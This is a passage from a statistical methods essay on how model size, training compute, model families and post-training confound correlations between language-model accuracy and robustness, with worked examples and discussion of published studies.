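|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.269 | −0.318 to −0.220 | 10 of 10 |
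| Straight line | −0.077 | −0.188 to 0.034 | 8 of 10 |
| With squares and a product term | −0.140 | −0.246 to −0.035 | 9 of 10 |
| Ranks | −0.148 | −0.245 to −0.050 | 9 of 10 |

The estimate nearly doubles when the adjustment uses ranks instead of a straight line, and only the straight-line interval includes zero. As in the twenty-model example, this is because the straight-line adjustment did not remove all the variation related to capability. The squares and product of the capability terms still explained about 30% of the remaining variation in shared mistakes and some of the variation in writing differences. On seven of the ten benchmarks, these explained parts were positively correlated, which hid part of the negative relation.

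Tieman and Markou prefer the rank version, and its close agreement with the squared-term version is a good reason to prefer it. But capability clearly accounts for much of the raw correlation of −0.269 under every form of control. The estimate also depends on which capability terms are included. With the accuracy gap alone, the rank-adjusted estimate was −0.053.

A study of accuracy and robustness could easily include a table like this one. If the sign or significance of the correlation changes between rows, readers should know that before they see a headline number.

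### Scores with a floor and a ceiling

Accuracy and robustness scores have a minimum and a maximum, so they can't keep rising by 15 points with every fourfold increase in model size. This limit causes much of the curvature in the relationship between scores and the logarithm of size.

The logit, which Taori and colleagues used for effective robustness, often makes the relation closer to linear. On a four-option test, it makes sense to convert accuracy to (A − 25%)/75% first, so that guessing counts as zero. The logit is defined only between 0 and 100%, exclusive, so the analyst needs a rule for handling perfect scores and models at or below the guessing rate.

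A logit transform may not fully straighten the curve of accuracy against model size. In the twenty-model example, the first fourfold increase in size raises average accuracy by 21 points and the last by 3, a ratio of seven to one. On a plain logit scale, the ratio is still more than four to one.

Transforming the scores cannot recover differences that a test did not measure. If all the large models score 98 or 99%, the differences between them are mostly luck, and their residuals are weak evidence of which model is better. Tieman and Markou found that several of their benchmarks were too easy for the stronger models, and they expect that this pulled their correlations toward zero. A partial correlation near zero on such a test may only mean that the test was too easy.

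### Comparing models in size groups

An analyst can also sort models into size groups and compare each model with its own group, instead of fitting a line or a curve. Subtracting the group's average from each score gives the residuals. *Linear Model and Extensions* shows that these are the same residuals as those from a regression with an indicator variable for each group, equal to 1 for its members and 0 for the rest.

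The method assumes nothing about the shape of the relation between groups. It works perfectly when every model in a group has the same size, as in the last row of the twenty-model table. It works badly when a group covers a wide range of sizes, because size still varies within the group. *Categorisation of built environment characteristics* cites work by Brenner and Blettner, who found that splitting a confounder into five or fewer categories tends to leave some confounding, while a linear term usually controls for the confounder even when the term's assumptions are violated. In the twenty-model example, splitting the models into two or three broad groups did leave confounding, but the linear term also left a good deal.

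Lunardi and colleagues used two broad groups of this kind, and sizes among the larger models spanned nearly a tenfold range. Neither correlation was computed at a fixed size, so size could still contribute to both.

*Statistical Analysis in the German National Cohort (NAKO)* adds that the choice of cut-points may be arbitrary. Language models have some natural cut-points, because developers release many models near 7 or 8 billion parameters and near 70 billion. Narrow groups around those sizes help, but they leave less data for estimating the correlation, and a model alone in its group contributes nothing. If the analyst of the 24 models used six groups instead of one line and still found −0.46, the interval would widen to between −0.76 and −0.01.

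Indicator variables can also remove the effects of other common causes, and the remaining correlation can depend on which cause the analyst removes. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, studied steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity. They tested whether steering works better when the examples used to build it form two well-separated clusters. One measure of separation correlated with success at 0.76, and at 0.74 after they removed either the differences between datasets or the differences between layers of the model. For another measure, the number of dimensions that the examples occupy, the correlation was 0.33 after they removed dataset differences and 0.07 after they removed layer differences. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that an unknown third variable could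 still explain their main result.

### Following one model through fine-tuning

A researcher can avoid adjusting for size by studying one model at a time. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) studied eight models this way: four sizes of OPT, three of OLMo2 and one SmolLM. The largest model in each family tended to score best on the kind of data it was trained on and on other data. The researchers warn that this doesn't show robustness is general, because size and ordinary accuracy are strong confounders.

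Each model was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using up to 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI. Accuracy was measured repeatedly during each run, both on the training dataset's own test set and on seven distribution-shifted test sets. The parameter count stays the same throughout a run, so it can't create a correlation between the original and shifted accuracies within that run.

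Ordinary accuracy still changes during a run and affects every shifted test. Boglioni and colleagues therefore predicted accuracy on each shifted test from ordinary accuracy and kept the residuals, which Taori and colleagues call effective robustness. They then correlated the residuals for each pair of shifted tests. A positive correlation means that when a model does better than predicted on one shifted test, it also tends to do better than predicted on the other.

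The sign of the partial correlation varied with the model and the pair of tests. SmolLM had a positive partial correlation for all 21 pairs of tests when fine-tuned on MNLI, but a negative one for 9 of the 21 when fine-tuned on SNLI. Larger models did not have consistently stronger correlations.

The form of the control also mattered here. The main results use a flexible curve to predict accuracy on the shifted tests, and an appendix repeats them with a straight line. The table gives both versions for one pair of tests, RTE and PAWS, after fine-tuning on MNLI. RTE is a general test of whether one sentence follows from another, and PAWS consists of word-scrambled sentence pairs that look like paraphrases.

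| Model | Partial correlation with a flexible curve | Partial correlation with a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | −0.99 | 0.00 |
| OLMo2 13B | −0.93 | +0.74 |
| OLMo2 32B | +0.29 | +0.95 |
| OPT 30B | +0.48 | +0.45 |
| SmolLM 3B | +0.56 | +0.80 |

For OLMo2 13B, whether the correlation is strongly negative or strongly positive depends on the choice between a curve and a line. The curve is probably the better choice, since across all the fits it explained 62% of the variance on average, against 45% for the line. Boglioni and colleagues also plot an example in which the line's residuals still follow a pattern as ordinary accuracy rises, while the curve's do not.

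Even so, the −0.93 deserves little weight. At its best checkpoint, OLMo2 13B averaged 61% on MNLI, 54% on RTE and 55% on PAWS, where guessing scores 50%, so the correlation describes small changes close to chance. Successive measurements from the same run also resemble each other, and each setting had only three runs. Boglioni and colleagues also found that partial correlations tended to be higher where the curve fitted better (r = 0.4), so some of the negative values may reflect poor fits. They leave that question open, partly because the measure of fit also depends on how much accuracy varied on each test.

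Even with size properly controlled for, a partial correlation may have opposite signs on different kinds of shifted test, because a model's accuracy can vary widely between them. OPT 30B, fine-tuned on SNLI, averaged 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS.

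## Model families and the number of independent observations

The interval of −0.73 to −0.06 for the 24 invented models was calculated as if the models were independent. Suppose they come from four families of six. Models in one family usually share most of their training data, an architecture, a post-training method and a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). If a developer filters the data in a way that raises exam scores but makes answers more sensitive to wording, all six of its models will tend to be more accurate and less robust than expected for their size. Because one decision affected all six models, their six points on the plot are not independent observations.

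### What 24 models are worth

Statisticians express this loss of information as a design effect. For families of M models each,

design effect = 1 + (M − 1) · ρ

effective sample size = number of models / design effect

where ρ measures how alike the members of a family are. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the same expression for the factor by which the ordinary formula understates the variance of a regression coefficient.

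For a correlation, ρ depends on both scores. Each model contributes its accuracy residual times its robustness residual, and ρ is the correlation between these products for two models of the same family. If accuracy residuals correlate at 0.45 within families and robustness residuals do too, ρ is about 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2. (If only one of the two scores runs in families, ρ is close to zero and there is little to correct.)

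With ρ at 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, so the 24 models are worth 12 independent ones. The partial correlation is still −0.46, but its interval becomes

standard error = 1/√(12 − 4) = 0.354

z ± 1.96 · 0.354 = −1.189 to 0.197

which converts back to −0.83 to 0.19. The data no longer rule out a correlation of zero.

| ρ | Effective sample size | 95% interval for the partial correlation |
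|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | −0.73 to −0.06 |
| 0.05 | 19.2 | −0.76 to 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 12 | −0.83 to 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | −0.93 to 0.58 |
| 1 | 4 | None; the formula divides by zero |

These intervals are approximate, but even a ρ of 0.05 makes the interval wide enough to include zero. Each additional model from the same four families adds less to the effective sample size, which can't exceed 4/0.2 = 20 when ρ is 0.2. Adding four more families of six models each would raise it from 12 to 24.

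The same arithmetic applies to test questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that developers of safety tests often generate many prompts from one template. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the effective number of prompts is about 29% of the nominal number.

Estimating ρ from how often two models give the same answer can be misleading. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models vote on whether each of many software packages involves cryptography. The number of yes votes per package had a variance of 1.17, compared with the 0.38 expected if the votes were independent. That is a design effect of 3.1, which makes the five models equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. But some of this agreement must come from models being right about the same packages, which would happen even if the models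 were unrelated.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) compared five fine-tuned versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two tests. Across all the questions pooled, the versions' right-or-wrong results correlated at about 0.90, but their average scores over the two tests would correlate at only 0.46 across new draws of similar questions. The shorter test supplied 9% of the questions but 91% of the chance variation in the average, and the versions agreed less on it. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects of the longer test instead of single questions, the figure rose to 0.92.

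The ρ in the design effect describes how much models in the same family deviate together from the trend across models, which none of these numbers measures. An analyst can estimate ρ directly from the two sets of residuals, though the estimate will be rough with four families.

### Opposite signs between and within families

A correlation across several model families mixes two comparisons, one between family averages and one between the members of each family. The two can have opposite signs, as in these nine invented models, which all have 7 billion parameters, so size doesn't affect either comparison.

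| Family | Accuracy of its three models | Consistency of the same models | Average accuracy and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50%, 54%, 58% | 80%, 78%, 82% | 54% and 80% |
| Q | 60%, 64%, 68% | 70%, 68%, 72% | 64% and 70% |
| R | 70%, 74%, 78% | 66%, 64%, 68% | 74% and 66% |

Within each family, accuracy and consistency correlate at +0.5. Across the three averages they correlate at −0.97, and across all nine models at −0.82. The numerator of the correlation splits exactly into the two parts:

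Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) = Σ n_f · (x̄_f − x̄)(ȳ_f − ȳ) + Σ(x − x̄_f)(y − ȳ_f)

Here x̄_f and ȳ_f are the averages of x and y in family f, and n_f is its number of models. The first sum on the right runs over families and the second over models. In the example, −396 = −420 + 24, so the between-family term is much larger in magnitude than the within-family term.

This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, argue that it is more common than people think, and that it is most likely when someone draws a conclusion about one level from data on another. A developer of family Q who wants to know whether raising accuracy will reduce consistency should care more about the +0.5 correlation, since the models behind it share most of their recipe. A buyer choosing between families might care about the −0.97 correlation,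 but it rests on three observations.

Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, found such a reversal in real data. They fine-tuned three models to find names in text in one African language, then tested them in another to see whether a model does better when its internal representations of the two languages are well aligned, meaning that a sentence and its translation are more alike than two unrelated sentences. The groups here are the three models, and each has 132 data points, one for each pair of languages.

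Pooling all 396 points gives a correlation of −0.18 between alignment and performance, but the correlations within the three models are +0.37, +0.51 and +0.60. The sign changes because AfriBERTa has the highest average alignment and the lowest average performance, while Serengeti shows the opposite pattern. The within-model correlations are the relevant ones for someone choosing a source language for a given model. They are less certain than they would be if each model's 132 points were independent, because the points come from pairs of only 12 languages, and each language appears in 22 pairs.

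Researchers who compare neural networks have known about this problem for some time. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (Yang, Theisen and colleagues, 2022), a study of 51 language models from eight families, cites earlier work in which a measure of model quality predicted opposite trends in subgroups and in the whole collection.

Pooling can also exaggerate or hide a correlation without reversing it. In *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, Ogunade (2026) used questions in 15 African languages to correlate several statistics of a model's internal activity with the benefit of passing a question to a bigger model. One statistic had a correlation of 0.296 across all languages but only 0.061 within languages, while another went from −0.009 to −0.127. Choosing between the two by their pooled correlations would have favored the one with the weaker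 correlation within languages.

### Allowing for families in the analysis

| Method | Main assumption | With few families |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed effects: compare each model with its family's average | Belonging to a family shifts all its members' scores equally | Still usable if each family has several members |
| Mixed model: treat the families' shifts as random draws | The shifts are unrelated to accuracy and size | Can't estimate the spread of the shifts well |
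| Shuffle scores within families | If there were no link, members of a family could swap scores | Still usable, but very small families allow few arrangements |
| Resample whole families | The families are independent draws from a larger population | Too few different resamples |
| Leave out one family at a time | The families are independent of one another | Reveals a dominant family; the standard error is rough |

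Fixed effects use one indicator variable per family, just as an analyst can use one per size group. *Repeated Measures Correlation* describes a similar method for people measured several times each, and warns that averaging each person's results first can be misleading. If the 24 models still had a partial correlation of −0.46 after both log size and family averages were removed, the interval would be −0.75 to −0.02. That is narrower than the interval for 12 effective models because the method removes the similarity within families instead of allowing for it. However, differences between families no longer count as evidence.

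A mixed model keeps some of the evidence from between families. In its simplest form it is

robustness = β₀ + β₁ · accuracy + β₂ · log size + u_f + error

where u_f is the shift for family f, drawn from a normal distribution. This assumes that u_f has nothing to do with accuracy, which is doubtful if better training data improves both of a family's scores. In that case β₁ is a blend of the relations between and within families. The usual solution is to give family average accuracy and each model's deviation from that average their own coefficients.

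Four families also give only a very rough estimate of how widely the shifts vary. Even if an analyst could observe the four shifts exactly, the 95% interval for their standard deviation would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate. Using one shift per family also ignores structure within each family. Two Llama 3.1 models, for example, probably have more in common with each other than with a Llama 2 model. *Computational Typology* (2025) makes this objection about families of human languages, where linguists turn to methods that use the whole family tree.

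To run a within-family shuffle, an analyst:

1. computes the correlation across all models;
2. randomly reassigns the robustness scores among the members of each family, never across families, and computes it again;
3. repeats this several thousand times and counts how often the shuffled correlation is at least as strong as the real one.

Shuffling within each family preserves the family averages, so differences between families can't produce a low p-value by themselves, but size still can. If the larger members of each family are both more accurate and more robust, shuffling breaks that pattern and the test detects a link that is due to size. Removing the effect of size first and then shuffling the residuals would approximately correct for this. Two families of three models allow only 36 arrangements, so the p-value could never be lower than about 0.028.

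Resampling whole families means drawing families at random with replacement, keeping all the members of each, and recomputing the correlation each time. The choice of what to resample can change the conclusion. Ogunade compared two models whose accuracies differed by 2.2 points. Resampling single questions gave an interval of 0.9 to 3.5 points, while resampling languages and then questions within them gave −3.5 to 8.3, which includes zero. Tieman and Markou resampled their 38 models rather than the 703 pairs they form, because each model belongs to 37 pairs.

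This method fails with four families because there are only 35 different resamples, and about a third of random draws contain just one or two of the families. *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) describes a related failure, in which a resample contains no group that received the treatment. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild cluster bootstrap in most cases. It keeps every group and, in its common form, randomly flips the signs of all the residuals in a group together. However, four families allow only 16 patterns of signs.

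Leaving out one family at a time is easy and often revealing. Suppose the slope β₁ for the 24 models is −0.42, and omitting each family in turn gives −0.50, −0.46, −0.40 and −0.10. Most of the relation evidently comes from the last family. These four results also give a standard error, called the jackknife, where G is the number of families:

√[ (G − 1)/G · Σ(slope without family f − full slope)² ] = √(0.75 × 0.1108) = 0.29

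With four families, the usual multiplier is 3.18 instead of 1.96, so the interval is about −1.34 to 0.50. *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient* cites a proof that a version of this method never understates the variance on average, even when groups differ in size. Simulations in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023) also favour jackknife-based methods when groups are few or unequal.

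Analyzing groups separately can show that a pooled result is unreliable even when it passes a permutation test on all the data. Ogunade tested whether statistics that depend more on language are also more distorted by pooling. Across 27 statistics from three models, the correlation was 0.415 (p = 0.032, permutation test). But it was 0.917 in one model and 0.133 in each of the other two, so Ogunade dropped the claim.

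### A published example with five families

In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) use a procedure worth copying, although their question was about languages. They tested 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters, five each from BLOOM, OPT, XGLM and Qwen3, and one SmolLM3. They fine-tuned each model on English and scored it on the same five tasks in other languages to measure its cross-lingual transfer. They then asked which measures of a model's internal activity were associated with better transfer.

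Two of the four measures, average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) and interlingual local overlap (ILO), looked about equally good at first. ANC compares each neuron's activity on a set of sentences with its activity on their translations. ILO measures how often the nearest neighbours of a word's representation come from other languages. All correlations in the table are rank correlations with transfer.

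| | ANC | ILO |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 models | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| After removing log size | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Shuffling within families | p = 0.40 | p = 0.014 |
| Without OPT, the one mainly English family | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| BLOOM only | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| OPT only | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Qwen3 only | +0.70 | +1.00 |
| XGLM only | −0.70 | −0.10 |

ANC passed the first test, because removing size hardly changed its correlation with transfer. But in 40% of the within-family shuffles, the correlation was at least as high as the real one. The order of the families is enough to produce a correlation of about 0.84, regardless of which member of a family has which score. Holmström and colleagues conclude that ANC's association depends on differences between families, and recommend ILO, which passed both tests.

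That conclusion about ANC is slightly too strong. ANC correlated positively with transfer in three of the four families, and a test on so few models can easily miss a real relation. ILO also isn't necessarily significantly better than ANC just because ILO passed the test and ANC failed it. Tieman and Markou handle such comparisons well by computing both correlations in every resample and taking the difference, which gives an interval for that difference.

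The procedure has a larger gap for anyone applying it to accuracy and robustness. Holmström and colleagues controlled for size and for family separately, never together. In OPT and Qwen3, average transfer rises with each increase in size, and ILO ranks the models in the same order as transfer. ILO therefore also ranks them by size, so controlling for size within either family would leave nothing to correlate. Neither size alone nor family differences alone can explain the result for ILO, but the two together could. To separate them, a study would need families with several models at each size, such as versions with different post-training.

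Holmström and colleagues call all their correlations associational. Training data, architecture and scale vary together across the five families, so the analysis can't separate their effects. Diverse training data, for example, could improve both the sharing of representations across languages and the transfer, without one affecting the other. They acknowledge that the effective sample size between families is closer to five than to 21. They suggest training models with matched architectures on different data mixtures, which would test the explanation directly.

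### Links between families

Resampling families and leaving them out both assume that the families are independent and that the analyst knows which model belongs to which. A developer's name is an unreliable guide to either. *PhyloLM* (2024), which applies methods from genetics to language models, notes that OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B Alpha both descend from Mistral 7B, although other groups made them. Grouping models by their base model is usually better. If developers have not disclosed the base model, the similarity of the models' outputs may help identify it. *PhyloLM* correctly reconstructed the family tree of five Mistral descendants with a known history.

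Even models with no known common ancestor make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
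| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 13% | 33% |
| Added by having the same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by having the same base architecture | 7.6 points | Not included |
| Added when both models are one standard deviation above average accuracy | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

The last three rows come from regressions that include these factors together. On HELM, high accuracy in both models adds about six times as much agreement as a shared developer. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, both on HELM, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models, but it would probably be wrong to count them as independent observations.

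Shared mistakes are only indirect evidence about a correlation between accuracy and robustness. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so competent models could agree on them without sharing training data. Still, the shared mistakes suggest that the strongest models are not fully independent, even when they come from different developers. In a comparison limited to these models, even the number of families may overstate the number of independent observations.

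## What parameter count leaves uncontrolled

Llama 2 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, yet Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found that the two perform about equally well. Meta trained the older model on 2 trillion tokens of text and the newer one on 15 trillion. A common estimate of training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, is

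C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. This gives 8.4 × 10²³ operations for Llama 2 70B and 7.2 × 10²³ for Llama 3 8B, so the two took about the same amount of computing to train.

An analyst who removes log size from the scores will find Llama 3 8B far more accurate than expected for its size. If the extra text also made its answers less sensitive to wording, its robustness residual will be high too. A few such models can produce a positive partial correlation even if neither score affects the other. (In the language of exchangeability, models of equal size may still differ in ways that affect both scores.)

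Several parts of a training recipe could act this way. The last column of the table gives the likely error in a correlation that adjusts only for size. Much of the table is based on reasoning, because few studies have measured how these parts of the recipe affect robustness.

| Common cause | Effect on accuracy | Effect on robustness | Error in the size-adjusted correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training text, and so more compute | Raises it | Probably raises it, because the model meets each fact in more wordings | Upward |
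| Cleaner training data | Raises it | Could lower it for typos, if the filter removes misspelt text | Downward, for typos |
| Distillation (training on a larger model's outputs) | Raises it above the usual level for the size | Unclear; a distilled 7B model was the least stable of ten in one audit | Either |
| Post-training | Raises it greatly where a test needs a readable answer | Usually raises it, but ends the perfect consistency of a model that always picked one option | Usually upward |
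| Reasoning before answering | Raises it on hard questions | Helped when researchers replaced the correct option; hurt with typos in GPT-5.4 | Either |
| Training on tasks like the test | Raises it | Raises it if the model learns the task; lowers it if the model learns particular wordings | Either |
| Release date | Stands for changes in all of the above | The same | Either |

### Training text and compute

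Size is a weak predictor of how much text a model was trained on. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list the size and training tokens of 56 base models (models before post-training). The 17 listed at exactly 7 billion parameters were trained on between 1 and 7 trillion tokens, while Pythia 6.9B was trained on only 0.3 trillion. Across all 56, the logarithms of size and tokens correlate at 0.27, so adjusting for size removes only about 7% of the variation in training text. It removes about 74% of the variation in compute, mainly because compute is calculated from size and tokens.

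For open models with published token counts, an analyst can enter log size and log tokens as separate controls, or replace both with log compute. Separate controls are more flexible but use one more degree of freedom. They may still miss much of what affects accuracy. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, size, tokens and instruction tuning together explained only 44% of the variance in accuracy. Some of the other 56% is chance, but the rest comes from parts of the training recipe that these variables don't describe.

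Distillation is especially hard to record. A distilled model's parameter and token counts don't include the compute used to train its teacher. Two 7B models with the same token count could therefore differ greatly in how much a teacher's compute contributed to their training.

### Total or active parameters

Mixture-of-experts models divide many of their parameters into blocks called experts and use only a few of these for each token. Qwen3 235B A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses about 22 billion for each token, while Gemma 4 31B uses all of its parameters. Foster and colleagues found that Gemma did better than Qwen3 on their questions about language and literature. Whether this is a smaller model beating a larger one depends on whether the analyst counts total parameters or only those active for each token.

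Switching from total to active parameters moves Qwen3 by about one unit on a base-10 logarithmic scale, the same distance as between a 7B model and a 70B one. Active parameters determine the computing needed for each token, so they are the right N in the compute formula. Total parameters limit how much the model can store. It isn't clear which matters more for robustness, so an analyst should compute the partial correlation controlling for each in turn and report any change in sign.

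### Post-training and reasoning

Foster and colleagues also compared versions of the same model at the same size. Human judges marked the answers to the original questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol marked the answers to reworded versions. Scores are percentages of the maximum.

| Model | Parameters | Original questions, human judges | Reworded questions, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 Base | 14B | 2.5 | 7.5 |
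| Ministral 3 Instruct | 14B | 34.9 | 27.9 |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning | 14B | 29.7 | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 Base | 671B | 2.7 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671B | 40.5 | 34.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671B | 49.1 | 38.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the stricter judge, so the difference between the last two columns does not measure a drop in accuracy. Within each column, however, the post-trained versions score 12 to 46 points higher than the base model of the same size. In a study that mixes base and post-trained models, this gap alone could make accuracy on original and reworded questions correlate, even after adjusting for size. The simplest remedy is to leave out the base models. Another is to add an indicator variable for post-training, although that treats all post-training as the same.

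Part of the gap may come from the test conditions, since the base models had shorter output limits and different prompts. The figures for Ministral Reasoning are also hard to interpret because it produced no readable answer for 35.5% of the reworded questions. When Foster and colleagues excluded these failures and compared the two post-trained Ministral models on the same remaining questions, Reasoning scored 29.8% and Instruct 28.3%. A researcher who counted every failure as a wrong answer would have mistaken an output problem for sensitivity to wording.

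Parameter count also doesn't control for how much a model reasons, which developers and users can often change. GPT-5.4's standard and thinking modes, for instance, have the same name but can differ in robustness. Researchers should therefore record the amount of reasoning and any limit on output length for each test run.

### Release date

Release date correlates with many things that affect the two scores, though it doesn't directly affect either. In the list of 56 models, the median size is 7 billion parameters both for those trained up to November 2023 and for those trained in 2024, but the median amount of training text rose from 1.0 to 2.8 trillion tokens. Developers also changed what the text contained. From late 2023, they began to report adding instruction data to pretraining, or choosing the data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores.

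Adding release date to a regression removes some of this confounding, but it doesn't show which change was responsible. König and colleagues list calendar time as a prominent confounder for this reason. Newer model families need less compute to reach a given score, which may be because architectures have improved or because training data increasingly resembles the tests.

Other variables can also be proxies for the same differences in training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also divided their models by language, comparing those trained mainly on English with those trained on English and Chinese. At equal compute, the bilingual models scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The language split groups several model families differently from the date split. Baichuan's models are bilingual but older, while Llama 3 is newer and mainly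 English. An analyst who controlled only for date could miss such a difference or attribute it to the Chinese text.

### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that both gaps had the same cause, which they call training on the test task. This means training a model on the kind of task a benchmark contains, such as answering multiple-choice questions. It differs from leaking the test into the training data because it doesn't require the benchmark's own questions. Developers consider it legitimate but rarely disclose how much of it they do.

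The researchers first measured the advantage of newer models with the regression

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + g + error

Here N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, and g is the accuracy of guessing. The constant c is the log compute below which a model can only guess. The coefficient θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute.

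They then fine-tuned every model for three passes over the same data and measured θ again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. Models already trained on plenty of similar material should gain little from this, so the others should catch up.

| Comparison, at equal compute | Difference on MMLU (points) | Difference on GSM8K (points) |
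|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same models after equal fine-tuning | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Older models with and without one round of practice | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups after equal fine-tuning | Under 1 | Under 1 |

The last two rows are a check on the method. The researchers gave some of the older models practice, which produced an advantage much like that of the newer models, then removed that advantage by fine-tuning both groups. The language gap also disappeared after equal fine-tuning. The researchers report similar results for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

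A change of question format supports the same conclusion. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, newer models had no advantage when the researchers scored each model on the answer to which it assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When the researchers listed the same answers as options to choose from, newer models scored 12 points higher than older ones. Their advantage apparently came from skill with the multiple-choice format rather than greater knowledge of science.

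Many studies measure robustness with multiple-choice questions, so training on the test task can push the correlation between robustness and accuracy in either direction. If a model always picks the same option because it handles the format badly, this training would raise its accuracy and lower its consistency, which looks like a trade-off. If a model's answers are erratic, the same training could raise both scores.

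### How equal fine-tuning changes the question

Someone studying robustness could copy this method by fine-tuning every model on the same questions, measuring accuracy and consistency afterwards, and then removing the effect of log compute from both. That would largely equalise practice at the task if the benefit of practice levels off and the fine-tuning is long enough to reach that level. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make this assumption explicitly. The fact that the older models caught up supports it but doesn't prove it.

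The results would describe the fine-tuned models. König and colleagues point out that the question shifts from how pretraining affects ability to how well a model adapts to the test task. Such results may suit a developer choosing a base model to fine-tune, but they don't suit a buyer who intends to use a chat model as released, because fine-tuning could have changed its robustness.

The fine-tuning data could also affect robustness directly. Part of the mathematics data comes from MetaMathQA, where many problems are reworded versions of existing ones. Training on these may teach a model to cope with rewording, so MetaMathQA would be a poor choice for equalising models before a paraphrase test. A dataset with one wording per question would be safer.

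Models given the same data may still be trained differently. Fine-tuning at the usual learning rate made Qwen 2, Llama 3 8B and three other newer models worse, so the researchers lowered the rate for these models. They also tried giving all the newer models whichever rate worked best for them on MMLU, and the advantage stayed below 1 point.

Equal fine-tuning does not remove differences in training text, data quality or distillation. It also requires access to a model's parameters, and here it took about 10,000 hours on H100 processors. It does not prove that newer models had made no other progress. Their estimated advantage on GSM8K that did not come from practice is 0.0 points, but the standard error is 3.2, so an advantage of about 6 points is still consistent with the data.

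### Guessed sizes

All these adjustments require facts that developers of commercial models often keep secret, so some researchers estimate the sizes of those models.

Foster and colleagues estimated the sizes of Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all 17 models, size correlated with the average human score at 0.56, or 0.68 by ranks, both statistically significant. Without the three estimates, none of the correlations with size was significant. The three commercial models scored highest, at 60% to 72%, while the best open model scored 51%, so assuming that the commercial models are also the largest tends to make larger models appear to do better. Foster and colleagues say that the pattern depends on the assigned sizes.

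The result without the estimates doesn't show that size is irrelevant. With only 14 models, a correlation must be at least about 0.53 to be significant, and two of them are base models, with 14 and 671 billion parameters, that both score close to zero.

Guessed parameter counts cause a different problem when size is the control variable, because they partly measure accuracy. People tend to guess that a better model is bigger, and some methods estimate a closed model's size from how many factual questions it answers correctly. Controlling for these estimates would remove some of the variation in accuracy that the analyst wants to study.

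In *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, Baxi (2025) used guessed model sizes to argue that robustness does not depend on size. An interviewer model questioned each of nine models about eight concepts, such as natural selection, while showing them less and less of a reference text. In the fourth of five turns, the interviewer mentioned an invented expert or finding to test whether the model would accept it. The resulting robustness index had a correlation of 0.083 with log size, and Baxi describes robustness as "orthogonal" to parameter count.

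The 95% interval runs from −0.58 to 0.68, so the data are compatible with a strong relation in either direction. Baxi says an interval this stable confirms the null result, but later cautions that nine models can reveal only large effects and recommends comparing sizes within a family.

Six of the nine models are commercial and have no published size. Baxi guesses 25 billion parameters for o4-mini, 60 billion for Grok 4 Fast and 175 billion for GPT-5, which is the published size of GPT-3 from 2020. Two of the three open models are mixtures of experts, so their size can be measured by total or active parameters. Across the three open models and the three guesses, the correlation between log size and the index is −0.43 using total parameters for the open models and about +0.1 using active ones.

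The index has a problem that better data on model size wouldn't fix. Its formula divides by a term that grows with factual accuracy in poorly organised answers, so being accurate in those answers lowers the score. Across the nine models, those that were more accurate on the question about the invented expert or finding tended to get lower robustness scores (rank correlation −0.82). Baxi reads this correlation as evidence that detecting errors is central to robustness, but its negative sign suggests that the index measures something else.

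### When size is an imperfect measure of the common cause

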